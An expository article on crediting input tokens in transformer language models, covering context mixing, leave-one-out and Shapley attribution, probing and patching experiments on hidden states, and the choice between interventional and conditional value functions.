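# Crediting input tokens when a transformer's hidden states already mix context

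## What does it mean to credit a token with a model's output?

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need*, originally for machine translation. When a model gives a wrong or alarming answer, we may want to know which input words produced it, and the usual reply is a score for each word. Transformers make this harder because, after a single layer, the vector at one word's position can already carry information about other words. Whether a score per word still means anything depends on what the score measures, which in turn depends on how a transformer works.

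### From text to hidden states

The model reads its input in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes the vocabulary as a fixed set of common word segments, such as "cious", "ing" and "pre". Common words like "is" often have their own token, and the set also includes single characters so that the model can spell out anything. For simplicity, we can treat each word as one token in the phrase "the key to the cabinets". *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) uses this phrase to study how a model chooses between a singular and a plural verb. The correct verb is singular ("the key to the cabinets is...") because "key" is singular, but the nearer noun, "cabinets", is plural and can lead the model to choose a plural verb.

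Each token in the vocabulary has a learned vector, its embedding. In the basic design, the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because otherwise it would ignore the order of the tokens. The sum is the first hidden state at that position. We write $x_i^l$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$. The first hidden state, $x_i^0$, depends only on token $i$ and its position.

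A layer then updates every hidden state in two steps, attention and a feed-forward network. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the steps in a form that makes the mixing easy to see. Attention runs in several parallel units called heads (the original transformer had eight per layer, and hidden states of 512 numbers). Each head multiplies the hidden state at position $i$ by a learned matrix to get a query vector $q_i$, and the hidden state at each position $j$ by another matrix to get a key vector $k_j$. (The term has nothing to do with the key to the cabinets.) The head compares the query with each key by a dot product and turns the results into attention weights with a softmax, a function that makes any list of numbers positive and scales it to sum to 1:

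$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A third matrix, $W_V$, turns each hidden state into a value vector. The head averages the value vectors by their attention weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ brings the average back to the width of the hidden state. The layer adds the output of all heads to the old hidden state:

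$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j^{l-1} W_V W_O$$

This addition is the residual connection: the old vector stays in the sum. The feed-forward network then works on each position separately. It multiplies by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function $g$, multiplies by a second matrix, and again adds the result to what was there:

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + g(x_i^{\text{mid}} W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

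These formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that current models apply before each of the two blocks.

The condition $j \le i$ in the sums is the causal mask. Models that write text from left to right, called decoders, give zero attention weight to every later position. The hidden state at "key" can therefore draw on "the" and "key" but never on "cabinets", however many layers there are, and the hidden state at the first position never includes information from other positions. The last position can draw on the whole input, so the model uses it to make the prediction. The model multiplies the final hidden state there by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

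Attention carries information from one position's hidden state into another's, a process called context mixing. Undoing this mixing is hard even within a single layer. A token contributes its own value vector to the weighted average, but it also helps set the weights, so its presence changes how much the other tokens contribute. The feed-forward network then applies a nonlinear function to the mixture, and the effect of the mixture is generally not the sum of the effects of its parts. From the second layer on, an attention weight of 0.6 on a position applies to the mixture already in that position's hidden state. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, made this point in arguing against reading attention weights as explanations.

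### Tokens and positions

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution as dividing the credit or blame for one prediction among the features of the input, with one number for each. For a language model, the features are usually tokens. But "how much did position 2 matter?" can refer to the input token or to the hidden state at that position. To measure how much the input token matters, an experimenter can change it and run the whole model again from the embeddings up. To measure how much the hidden state matters, the experimenter can leave the text alone, overwrite the hidden state at position 2 after a chosen layer, and run the remaining layers. Researchers call this second experiment activation patching when the replacement vector comes from another run of the model.

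Crediting the hidden state at a position and crediting the input word there can give opposite answers. After the last layer of a decoder, the prediction depends only on the hidden state at the final position, which in the running example is the position of "cabinets". That hidden state therefore gets all the credit at that layer, even though the word "cabinets" pushes the model toward the wrong verb. A reader who mistook the hidden state's credit for the word's would get the explanation backwards.

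A cleaner demonstration comes from Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, who had models complete rhyming couplets. The first line might end in "fright", followed by a newline token, and the model has to write a second line that ends in a rhyme. They took the hidden state at one position and layer from a run with a different rhyme word, put it into the original run, and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the swap at the rhyme word worked well in the early layers and lost most of its force around layer 30. The swap at the newline gained force at the same depth and reached a 63% switch rate at layer 33. The newline token is identical in both runs and rhymes with nothing. So the token that matters is the rhyme word, and the hidden state that matters in the later layers is the one at the newline, and both statements are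 true of the same model on the same task. (The 63% is an average over only five pairs of prompts, with single pairs between 40% and 90%.)

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the swap at the newline had almost no effect at any layer, even though a linear classifier could recover the coming rhyme from the hidden state there. A hidden state can therefore contain information that the model doesn't use.

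Punctuation shows the same difference between a word and the hidden state at its position. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a direction in hidden-state space that tracks whether a text is positive or negative. Removing that direction eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Removing it only at commas, which are neither positive nor negative themselves, caused nearly half of that loss. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, found a stronger effect in GPT-2, a small, early model that they had trained on short logic questions. In its later layers, they could set every hidden state to zero except those at periods and question marks, and accuracy stayed high. This does not hold for all transformers, since they found no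 layer of Gemma in which punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for the answer.

Deleting punctuation from the text, however, lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, only from 43.0% to 41.9% in *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025). The models and tasks differ too much for a strict comparison with the GPT-2 result, but the two findings are compatible, because a model may gather information at other tokens when the punctuation is gone.

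If the hidden state at position $i$ no longer represents token $i$ alone, it is unclear what justifies saying that token $i$ caused the output. Part of the answer is that the whole network is still a function from tokens to probabilities, so one can change a token and recompute the output however thoroughly the layers mix context. Mixing casts doubt on inferences from a quantity measured inside the network to a claim about an input token. Even when one changes the tokens directly, the effect of one token usually depends on which others are present, so "the" contribution of a token needs a definition.

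### Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values

Game theory supplies the vocabulary. The players are the items that share the credit, here tokens. The value function $v(S)$ says what the model's output counts as when only the players in the set $S$ are present, for instance the probability of a singular verb. With $N$ for the set of all players, the leave-one-out score of player $i$ is the change in output when that player alone goes missing:

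$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Removing one token at a time requires only one run of the model per token, plus one for the full input. But Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) point out in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that it fails badly when the input is redundant. Suppose a prompt states a crucial fact twice and either statement would be enough. Removing one changes nothing because the other remains, so both score zero even though the answer depends on that fact.

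The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, avoids this by considering every possible set of companions. Put the $n$ players in some order, add them one at a time, and note how much the output changes when player $i$ arrives. The Shapley value $\phi_i$ is the average of that change over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \left[ v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R) \right]$$

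where $P_i^R$ is the set of players that come before $i$ in the order $R$. In the case of the twice-stated fact, whichever statement arrives first gets the credit, and each comes first in half of the orders, so the two share it equally.

The usual argument for this formula is that it is the only one to satisfy four conditions:

- **Null player:** a player whose arrival never changes the output, whatever the others present, gets zero.
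- **Symmetry:** two players whose arrival always makes the same difference get the same score.
- **Additivity:** if the value function is the sum of two others, each player's score is the sum of its scores under those two.
- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the whole payoff, $v(N)$, on the convention that $v(\emptyset) = 0$. If the output with no players is not zero, they add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

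Sarpong and Commey sketch why only the Shapley value satisfies these axioms. Any value function with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ is a weighted sum of simple games. Each game has a group of players, and its payoff is 1 if every member of the group is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group are null players, so they get nothing. By symmetry and efficiency, the members split the payoff evenly. Additivity then fixes the scores for the full game.

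It is debatable how well these conditions suit language models. The null player condition is hard to object to. Efficiency is more questionable, because it requires the method to divide all of the credit among individual tokens, even when part of it belongs to a combination of them. Exact calculation also takes many runs of the model, since $n$ players form $2^n$ sets and an input of 20 tokens already needs about a million runs. In practice, researchers estimate the credit by sampling random orders.

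### The key to the cabinets

Take "key" and "cabinets" as the players, hold the other three words fixed, and let $v(S)$ be the probability that the model gives to a singular verb. The following numbers are invented. With neither noun present the model is undecided, $v(\emptyset) = 0.5$. With "key" alone the probability is 0.95, with "cabinets" alone 0.2, and with both 0.8. Two players can arrive in two orders:

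| Order of arrival | Credit to "key" | Credit to "cabinets" |
|---|---|---|
| "key", then "cabinets" | 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.8 − 0.95 = −0.15 |
| "cabinets", then "key" | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.525 | −0.225 |

The signs fit the grammar, and the scores sum to 0.3, the difference between the undecided 0.5 and the actual 0.8. The leave-one-out scores, 0.6 for "key" and −0.15 for "cabinets", sum to 0.45, which does not equal that difference.

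The gap comes from interaction between the two nouns. "Key" alone adds 0.45 to the probability and "cabinets" alone subtracts 0.3, so the pair would raise it by 0.15 if their effects added up, but the pair raises it by 0.3. The extra 0.15 appears only when both nouns are present. Leave-one-out credits each noun with the full 0.15, which counts it twice, while the Shapley value gives each noun half. The even split is a rule for sharing credit that is fair by the four conditions, but no measurement of the model could show that half of the extra 0.15 came from "key".

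The scores also depend on which words can receive credit, which output is scored, and what replaces a missing word. Someone has to make these choices before calculating anything, and Sarpong and Commey state that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

This calculation doesn't use hidden states. Two networks that gave the same four probabilities would get identical scores, even if one mixed the two nouns in its first layer and the other kept them separate until its last.

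One response to mixing is to change the input and measure how the output changes. The appeal of this approach is that it requires no claim about what happens inside the model. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values both work this way. The drawback is that the model has to run on altered text, which may be very different from its training data.

The other response is to trace each token's share through the mixing, layer by layer. Abnar and Zuidema did this using only attention weights. *DePass* (2025) is more ambitious. It splits every hidden state into one additive part per input token and carries the parts to the output, where they sum to the logit. Tracing doesn't require altering the input text, but it does require a rule for dividing what the nonlinear steps have blended, and nothing in the network determines that rule. Abnar and Zuidema evaluated their traced scores partly by comparing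 them with the effect of blanking out each token in turn, so their evaluation still relied in part on changing the input.

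## How far does context mix inside the model?

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studies BERT, a 12-layer transformer from Google trained to fill in blanked-out words. BERT has no causal mask, so each position can draw on words to its left and right. The paper measures whether the original token can be recovered from a hidden state, and how much that token contributed to it compared with the rest of the input. The two results seem to conflict.

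### Recovering the token and measuring its share

To test whether a token can be recovered from its hidden state, Brunner and colleagues ran 408 short passages (21,723 tokens) through BERT. For each layer, they trained a linear map to predict a position's input embedding from its hidden state. A token counted as recovered if the prediction was closer to its own embedding than to any other embedding in the same passage. After the last layer, the map still recovered 93% of tokens.

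That number makes the test look harder than it is. The map only has to choose among the tokens of one passage, 58 on average, not the whole vocabulary. The embeddings also include position, so a map could score well partly by recovering the token's position. Brunner and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because earlier research found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3.

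To measure contribution, they used gradients. Nudge the embedding at position $i$ slightly, see how strongly the hidden state at position $j$ responds, and divide by the total response to all the input tokens:

$$c_{ij}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial x_j^l / \partial x_i^0 \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial x_j^l / \partial x_k^0 \rVert}$$

The shares for one hidden state sum to 1. A token's share of the hidden state at its own position fell quickly:

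| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

An even split among 58 tokens would give each about 1.7%. The original token still has roughly six times that share at the end, but nearly nine tenths of the measured sensitivity is to other tokens.

An early version of the paper emphasized that tokens become progressively less identifiable with depth. The final version emphasizes that they largely keep their identity, even though mixing is strong. Both descriptions fit the data, because how reliably a token can be recovered from a hidden state is different from how much it contributes to that state. For example, a hidden state might consist of two numbers. The first is 0.1 or −0.1, depending on which of two words stood at the position, and the second is anywhere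 between −10 and 10, depending on the context. The word accounts for very little of the vector, yet the sign of the first number always identifies it. Something similar must happen in BERT. In the last layer, another token contributes more than the original at 30% of positions, but recovery fails at only about 7%, so the map often recovers the original token even where another contributes more.

The shares are based on gradients, which measure how a vector responds to a tiny change in a token's embedding. They may not predict the effect of swapping one word for another, which is a larger change, and a share of 10.7% does not mean that 10.7% of the vector "is" the token.

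### What a decoder's hidden states retain

BERT is old and small, and current language models are decoders. For decoders, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last position, so the prompt can in principle be recovered from that state.

Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two prompts' final hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. With smooth activation functions, this distance is a real-analytic function, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a measure-zero set of parameter values. It is not zero everywhere, because some parameter values make the last position attend almost entirely to the first token on which the prompts differ. The probability that a randomly initialised model gives both prompts the same final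 hidden state, called a collision, is therefore zero. They also show that gradient descent does not move the parameters to values that cause a collision. They found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. The guarantee does not cover quantised models, which use coarsely rounded numbers.

They also give a procedure for recovering the text from the hidden states at all positions of one layer. The hidden state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the procedure tries each token in the vocabulary until the computed state matches the observed one. It then uses the first token to find the second in the same way, and so on to the end of the text.

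Input text can be recovered from hidden states in practice too. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) reconstructed the exact text of ten-token prompts from GPT-2's last-layer states in up to 97.5% of cases, and most failures involved common function words. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens from the internal states of large language models.

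If the final hidden state determines the whole prompt, it contains information about every token, including tokens that made no practical difference to the prediction. Whether a token can be recovered from the hidden state is therefore nearly useless as a measure for attribution. To assign credit, we need to know how much a token changes the hidden state or, better, how the later layers process that change.

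Decoders also mix in a large amount of context. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) splits the hidden states of GPT-2 Medium into the token's embedding and a contextual part. The embedding has a length of about 3.1 throughout, while the contextual part grows from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23. The two also point in partly opposite directions (a cosine of about −0.35), which the paper interprets as context overwriting the token. That interpretation may be a little strong, because what the layers add to the embedding can also include computation on the token itself, such as a feed-forward network filling in facts about a name.

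In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied which words absorb the most context. They tested ten models, eight of them decoders with up to 32 billion parameters, and used the small Llama 3.2-1B as their main example. They put each of 800 words into the same 128 sentence templates and compared the word's hidden states across the 128 sentences. The more these differ, the more context the word has absorbed. They also measured how much information each word carries by itself. To do this, they inserted the word into 150 questions, such as one asking the model to judge the word's gender, and checked how far the answers moved from the average over all words. Words that carried little information, such as pronouns, absorbed more context than specific words such as famous names.

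Part of that variation may come from predicting the next token rather than from storing context. Kim (2026) points out in *Which State Should Prediction Read?* that each hidden state in a decoder does both: it stores context for later tokens and predicts the next one. The best continuation after "he" depends heavily on the sentence, so the hidden state there would vary even if no later position used it.

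A different test gives a similar ranking, though. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained a copy of each model to reconstruct the preceding text from the hidden states at a single position. Across models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, the reconstruction worked best from determiners and punctuation and worst from nouns, so the hidden states at tokens with little meaning of their own seem to hold the most context.

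### Value Zeroing

None of these measures says which position a hidden state draws on in a given layer. Attention weights look like an obvious answer, but they leave out the value vectors, the residual connection and the feed-forward network. Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, proposed a more direct experiment called Value Zeroing. Set the value vector at position $j$ to zero in every head of one layer, run the rest of that layer as usual, and compare the new output at position $i$ with the original:

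$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(x_i^{l,\neg j},\; x_i^l\right)$$

Here $x_i^{l,\neg j}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ computed without position $j$'s value vector. A larger distance means that position $i$ depended more on position $j$ in that layer.

The method leaves the query and key vectors unchanged so that the attention weights stay the same and only the content at $j$ is removed. Deleting the whole hidden state at $j$ would also change the attention weights, so the result would mix the loss of $j$'s information with the effects of a new attention pattern.

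Mohebbi and colleagues compared context-mixing scores on grammar problems in which a single word settles the answer. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", BERT has to choose between "do" and "does", and only "pictures" determines which is right. BERT was correct in 96% of cases, so it must have used the decisive word. Raw attention weights identified that word less well than random scores did, while Value Zeroing identified it better than the other scores at every layer. One competing score covered attention, the residual connection and the first normalisation step, but not the feed-forward network. It made it look as if BERT could not use the decisive word at all, which shows that a score covering only part of a layer can badly misrepresent the mixing.

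The experiments used BERT and two similar models, all small by current standards. The score also has a limit that larger experiments would not remove. Like an attention weight, $C_{ij}$ refers to the hidden state at position $j$, which from the second layer on already mixes information from several tokens. Tracing the score back to the input tokens requires chaining the layers together, for example by attention rollout, or splitting every vector into a part for each token.

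### Where the information goes

Several experiments show that a word's information moves to other positions rather than only fading at its own, so its own position may not be the right place to look for it.

A comma can carry information from the phrase before it. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b, an open decoder, short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and the model had to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. They swapped in value vectors from a story with the opposite preferences while holding the attention patterns fixed. Swapping only at the words before the commas lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, and swapping only at the commas lowered it by 37%. So a comma after "John hates parties" mattered about as much as the phrase itself. In a version with periods, the relative effect of the punctuation grew with distance.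 The periods had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases when the question followed directly, and 1.15 times when 22 irrelevant tokens came in between.

Names and long words show that a hidden state can lose information about the token at its own position. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict the current token and its neighbours from hidden states in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", or of a word that the tokeniser splits into several pieces, the probes' accuracy for the current and previous tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Other tokens did not show this drop. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole. This makes sense for a word like "northeastern", which Llama-2 splits into "n",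 "ort", "he" and "astern".

"Erasure" may be too strong a word, because a linear probe can fail even when the information is still there. By the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, the token should remain recoverable in principle. The failed probe shows that the token is no longer available in the linear form in which Brunner and colleagues found it in BERT, though their test was far easier, with a few dozen candidates rather than the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary.

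Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested whether a model's later layers still need the hidden states at earlier token positions. They asked three 32-layer decoders for the capitals of countries and, after a chosen layer, replaced the hidden states at all earlier positions with random vectors of the same length. Doing this in roughly the last 30% of the layers did not change accuracy. They also replaced the hidden state at "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?" with the one for "France" from another prompt. The answer changed to "Paris" when they made the swap in the earlier layers but stayed "Rome" in the top third.

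The cut-off depends on the task and the model. On simple sums, a model trained for mathematics tolerated the random vectors only in the last 10% of its layers. On a reading-comprehension test, Mistral-7B tolerated no such change until almost the last layer. Late attention can therefore matter for some tasks and models.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) trace the most complete route in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, which studies models that take both images and text. They paired an image of a railing at a cliff edge with one of two questions that differ by a single word, "Can I stand behind the railing?" or "Can I stand beyond the railing?", and the model had to judge whether the combination was safe. For pairs that the model judged correctly, they patched hidden states from the safe run into the unsafe run and measured how much of the safe verdict came back, with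 1 meaning a full return.

In the first layers, copying the state at the changed word gave 0.99 to 1.02 across three models. In later layers, that effect faded, and the effect of copying the states at the text after the word peaked at 0.52 to 0.79. Copying the state at the final token did almost nothing until a certain layer, then gave 0.91 to 0.96 from that layer on. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, this change came at layer 45 of 64.

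They also blocked attention between chosen positions. Blocking the final token's attention to the changed word in all layers at once left at least 92% of the gap between the two verdicts. Blocking its attention to the text in between, in the layers around the change, left only 18% to 51%. The final token gets the information indirectly, from positions whose words are identical in both runs. The word "beyond" causes the whole difference between the verdicts, because nothing else in the input differs, but that difference hardly depends on direct attention from the final token to "beyond".

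### Removing a word and blanking a hidden state

We can now say exactly why an experiment on a hidden state gives no score for a word. Write $t_1, \dots, t_n$ for the input tokens. In a decoder, each hidden state after layer $l$ is a function of the tokens up to its position, and the output is a function of all the hidden states in that layer:

$$x_j^l = H_j(t_1, \dots, t_j), \qquad \text{output} = G(x_1^l, \dots, x_n^l)$$

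Changing the token $t_i$ and rerunning the model can change every hidden state from position $i$ onward. Blanking $x_i^l$ changes only one input of $G$. This doesn't isolate the effect of $t_i$, because it also removes what earlier tokens contributed to position $i$ and leaves what $t_i$ has already contributed to later positions.

In the capitals task, the word "Italy" determines the answer, but overwriting its hidden state in the top third of the layers gives it no credit. By contrast, the hidden state of the comma after "John hates parties" gets a great deal of credit, nearly all of it for what other words contributed. Value Zeroing changes less than overwriting does, because it leaves the position's own hidden state in place and removes only what other positions would receive from it in one layer. But that hidden state also already mixes in information from other words.

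Researchers can also mistake evidence about words for evidence about hidden states. When Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted common function words from exam questions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 36.5%, and they took this as support for the idea that models store context at such words. But removing function words also makes a question harder to understand, and the model recomputes all the remaining hidden states from the damaged text. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that the words matter, but not how much of their importance comes from information the model had stored at their positions.

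Substituting $H_j$ into $G$ gives the output as a function of the tokens, however much the layers mix context. Changing a token and blanking its hidden state are the same only at the embeddings, before any mixing. Even there, blanking a token means replacing it with something else.

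## What should stand in for a removed token?

In the worked example with "the key to the cabinets", the model gave a singular verb a probability of 0.2 when "cabinets" was present and "key" was missing. To get such a number, someone has to choose what the model receives in place of "key", because its input can't contain a gap. The input could be "the to the cabinets", "the Tuesday to the cabinets" or "the door to the cabinets", and the probability of a singular verb would probably differ each time. The Shapley formula doesn't determine this choice, because it takes the value function $v(S)$ as given. Sarpong and Commey describe the choice as often the most consequential one in a Shapley calculation.

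Most of the debate about what should replace a removed input concerns models that take tables instead of text. A bank's model, for instance, might use an applicant's age, income and years in work, and each of these columns is called a feature. The options for replacing an input are easier to see in tables, and most of them also apply to words.

### Two value functions

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input to explain, $x_S$ its features in the set $S$, and $X_{\text{rest}}$ random values for the features outside $S$. The interventional value function draws the absent features from their marginal distribution, the one they have across the whole data set, without regard to the present features:

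$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\right], \qquad X_{\text{rest}} \sim p(X_{\text{rest}})$$

The conditional value function draws them from their distribution among cases that share the present features:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}}) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

Suppose the applicant is 19 and we remove the years in work. The interventional rule replaces that value with one from a randomly chosen applicant, so the model's input may describe a 19-year-old with thirty years of experience. The conditional rule chooses only from other 19-year-olds. If several features are absent, each rule takes all their values from a single applicant, so the absent features stay consistent with one another. The two rules give the same answer when the features are independent, and in general only then.

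People have often used one of the two expectations, conditional or interventional, while citing the other. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) describe an example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. SHAP's creators defined this popular software package for Shapley values with the conditional expectation, but found that hard to compute, so they approximated it with the interventional one. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues think this was a mistake because the interventional expectation was already the right quantity.

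### An input the model never reads

Their main example needs only two coins. Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Both coins are fair, and they agree with probability $p$. The model reports the first coin and ignores the second, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and both coins have come up heads. The average output is 0.5 and the actual output is 1, so there is 0.5 of credit to share. Janzing and colleagues work out the case where the coins always agree, but the calculation is just as easy for any $p$:

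| Coins present | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin 2 | 0.5 | $p$ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when coin 2 is present alone. The interventional rule tosses coin 1 afresh, so the expected output is 0.5. Under the conditional rule, heads on coin 2 is evidence about coin 1, which is then heads with probability $p$. Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives the interventional Shapley values:

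$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.5 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0$$

and the conditional ones:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - p) = 0.75 - \tfrac{p}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(p - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac{p - 0.5}{2}$$

If the coins are independent ($p = 0.5$), the two methods agree. At $p = 0.9$, the conditional values are 0.3 and 0.2. At $p = 1$, they are 0.25 each, so half the credit goes to an input the model never reads.

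This does not violate the null player condition, which gives zero to any player whose arrival never changes the payoff. That condition applies to the value function, not the model, and adding coin 2 does change $v_{\text{cond}}$. The uniqueness theorem for Shapley values applies equally to both value functions, so it can't rule out this result or settle which function to use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, proposed a stricter condition called Dummy, which applies to the model itself. Conditional Shapley values do not satisfy Dummy, which requires that a feature get zero if changing it never changes $f$.

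### Intervening on the input or on the world

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature in the world, such as a person's actual age, from the number entered into the model. The word "interventional" can mislead because their interventions change only the number. The method needs only the causal fact that a program's inputs cause its output, which implies nothing about what would happen if the person grew older.

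Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, wanted to include what happens in the world. They define the value of $S$ as the expected output when someone sets the real features in $S$ to their observed values and lets the consequences follow:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right]$$

The $do$ stands for setting a variable rather than observing it. Causal Shapley values are called "causal" because "interventional" already referred to the method that ignores causal links between features.

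In the coin example, the causal values depend on why the coins agree. If someone sets coin 1 by looking at coin 2, then turning coin 2 to heads makes heads on coin 1 more likely, and the causal values equal the conditional ones. If someone sets coin 2 by looking at coin 1, then turning coin 2 doesn't affect coin 1, and the causal values equal the interventional ones. They also equal the interventional ones if a third object controls both coins. The model and the data are identical in all three cases, so we can't tell from them which answer is right.

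Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. Interventional Shapley values give the same explanation for two days at 13 degrees, one in autumn and one in winter, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Causal Shapley values give the season some of the credit, because the season affects the temperature.

For a prompt, the equivalent would be a causal account of how each word led the writer to choose the others. Such an account is rarely available, so the practical choice for text is between the interventional and conditional rules.

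### The case for intervening

Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation should show what setting one input does, which requires keeping the other inputs from changing with it. Conditioning on coin 2 also shifts the odds of coin 1, so the method credits coin 2 with coin 1's effect.

Sundararajan and Najmi warn that the conditional method can give a large score to a feature the model ignores, which could mislead a fairness audit checking whether the model uses that feature. They saw this effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used three of ten measurements, but the conditional method gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

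They also show that the conditional method is fragile when it relies directly on data. To estimate $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$, the method averages the model's output over the recorded cases that match $x$ on every feature in $S$. If each feature value of $x$ is unique in the data, the only matching case is $x$ itself. The first feature added then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal score whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to produce this result. Text has nearly the same problem. Single words recur often, but a few dozen words of an ordinary prompt usually match no other document, so the conditional method needs a language model to supply the missing cases.

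### The case for staying on the data distribution

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, reply that combining features from different cases produces inputs that never occur, and that a neural network's output on such inputs means little. They call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem. The objection is serious because training does not directly constrain what a network does with off-distribution inputs.

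They tested it on an artificial outlier-detection task where they knew the right explanation. Each case had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden bit. In 1% of cases, the first five features read the opposite of the hidden bit, which made those cases outliers. They trained a detector that was 100% accurate. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the highest scores. With very little noise, a quarter of the interventional explanations failed this test, and with the most noise, two thirds did. Conditional explanations failed far less often. Interventional explanations failed more because a splice of two normal cases often has readings that disagree, so the detector correctly flags it as an outlier.

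The task favours their side, since outliers here are outliers only because they break a correlation. But the same thing could easily happen with text. If the output being studied is a judgement that a message looks suspicious or garbled, carelessly removing words may itself trigger that judgement.

Frye and colleagues also object that interventional scores can differ between models that behave identically on all real data. This happens with the coins at $p = 1$, where the only possible outcomes are two heads and two tails. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 x_2$ all output 1 for two heads and 0 for two tails. Their interventional values are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25), respectively, but their conditional values are all (0.25, 0.25).

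To show that this matters, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The average interventional score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores stayed similar. Frye and colleagues regard the zero as a failure, because the predictions still follow sex through other features. Janzing and colleagues could answer that zero is correct if the second network really ignores that input. An auditor would want to know both whether the network uses the sex input and whether its predictions follow sex through other features. More worryingly, Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that removal methods can give misleading results when a model behaves differently on off-distribution inputs.

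Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, also defend the conditional rule. They warn that assuming independent features "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model, and extend Kernel SHAP, a standard way of estimating Shapley values, to dependent features. But they treat the conditional values as the true ones when they measure accuracy, so someone who wants the interventional values would not call the original method wrong.

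### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither rule is right in general. They describe interventional values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data.

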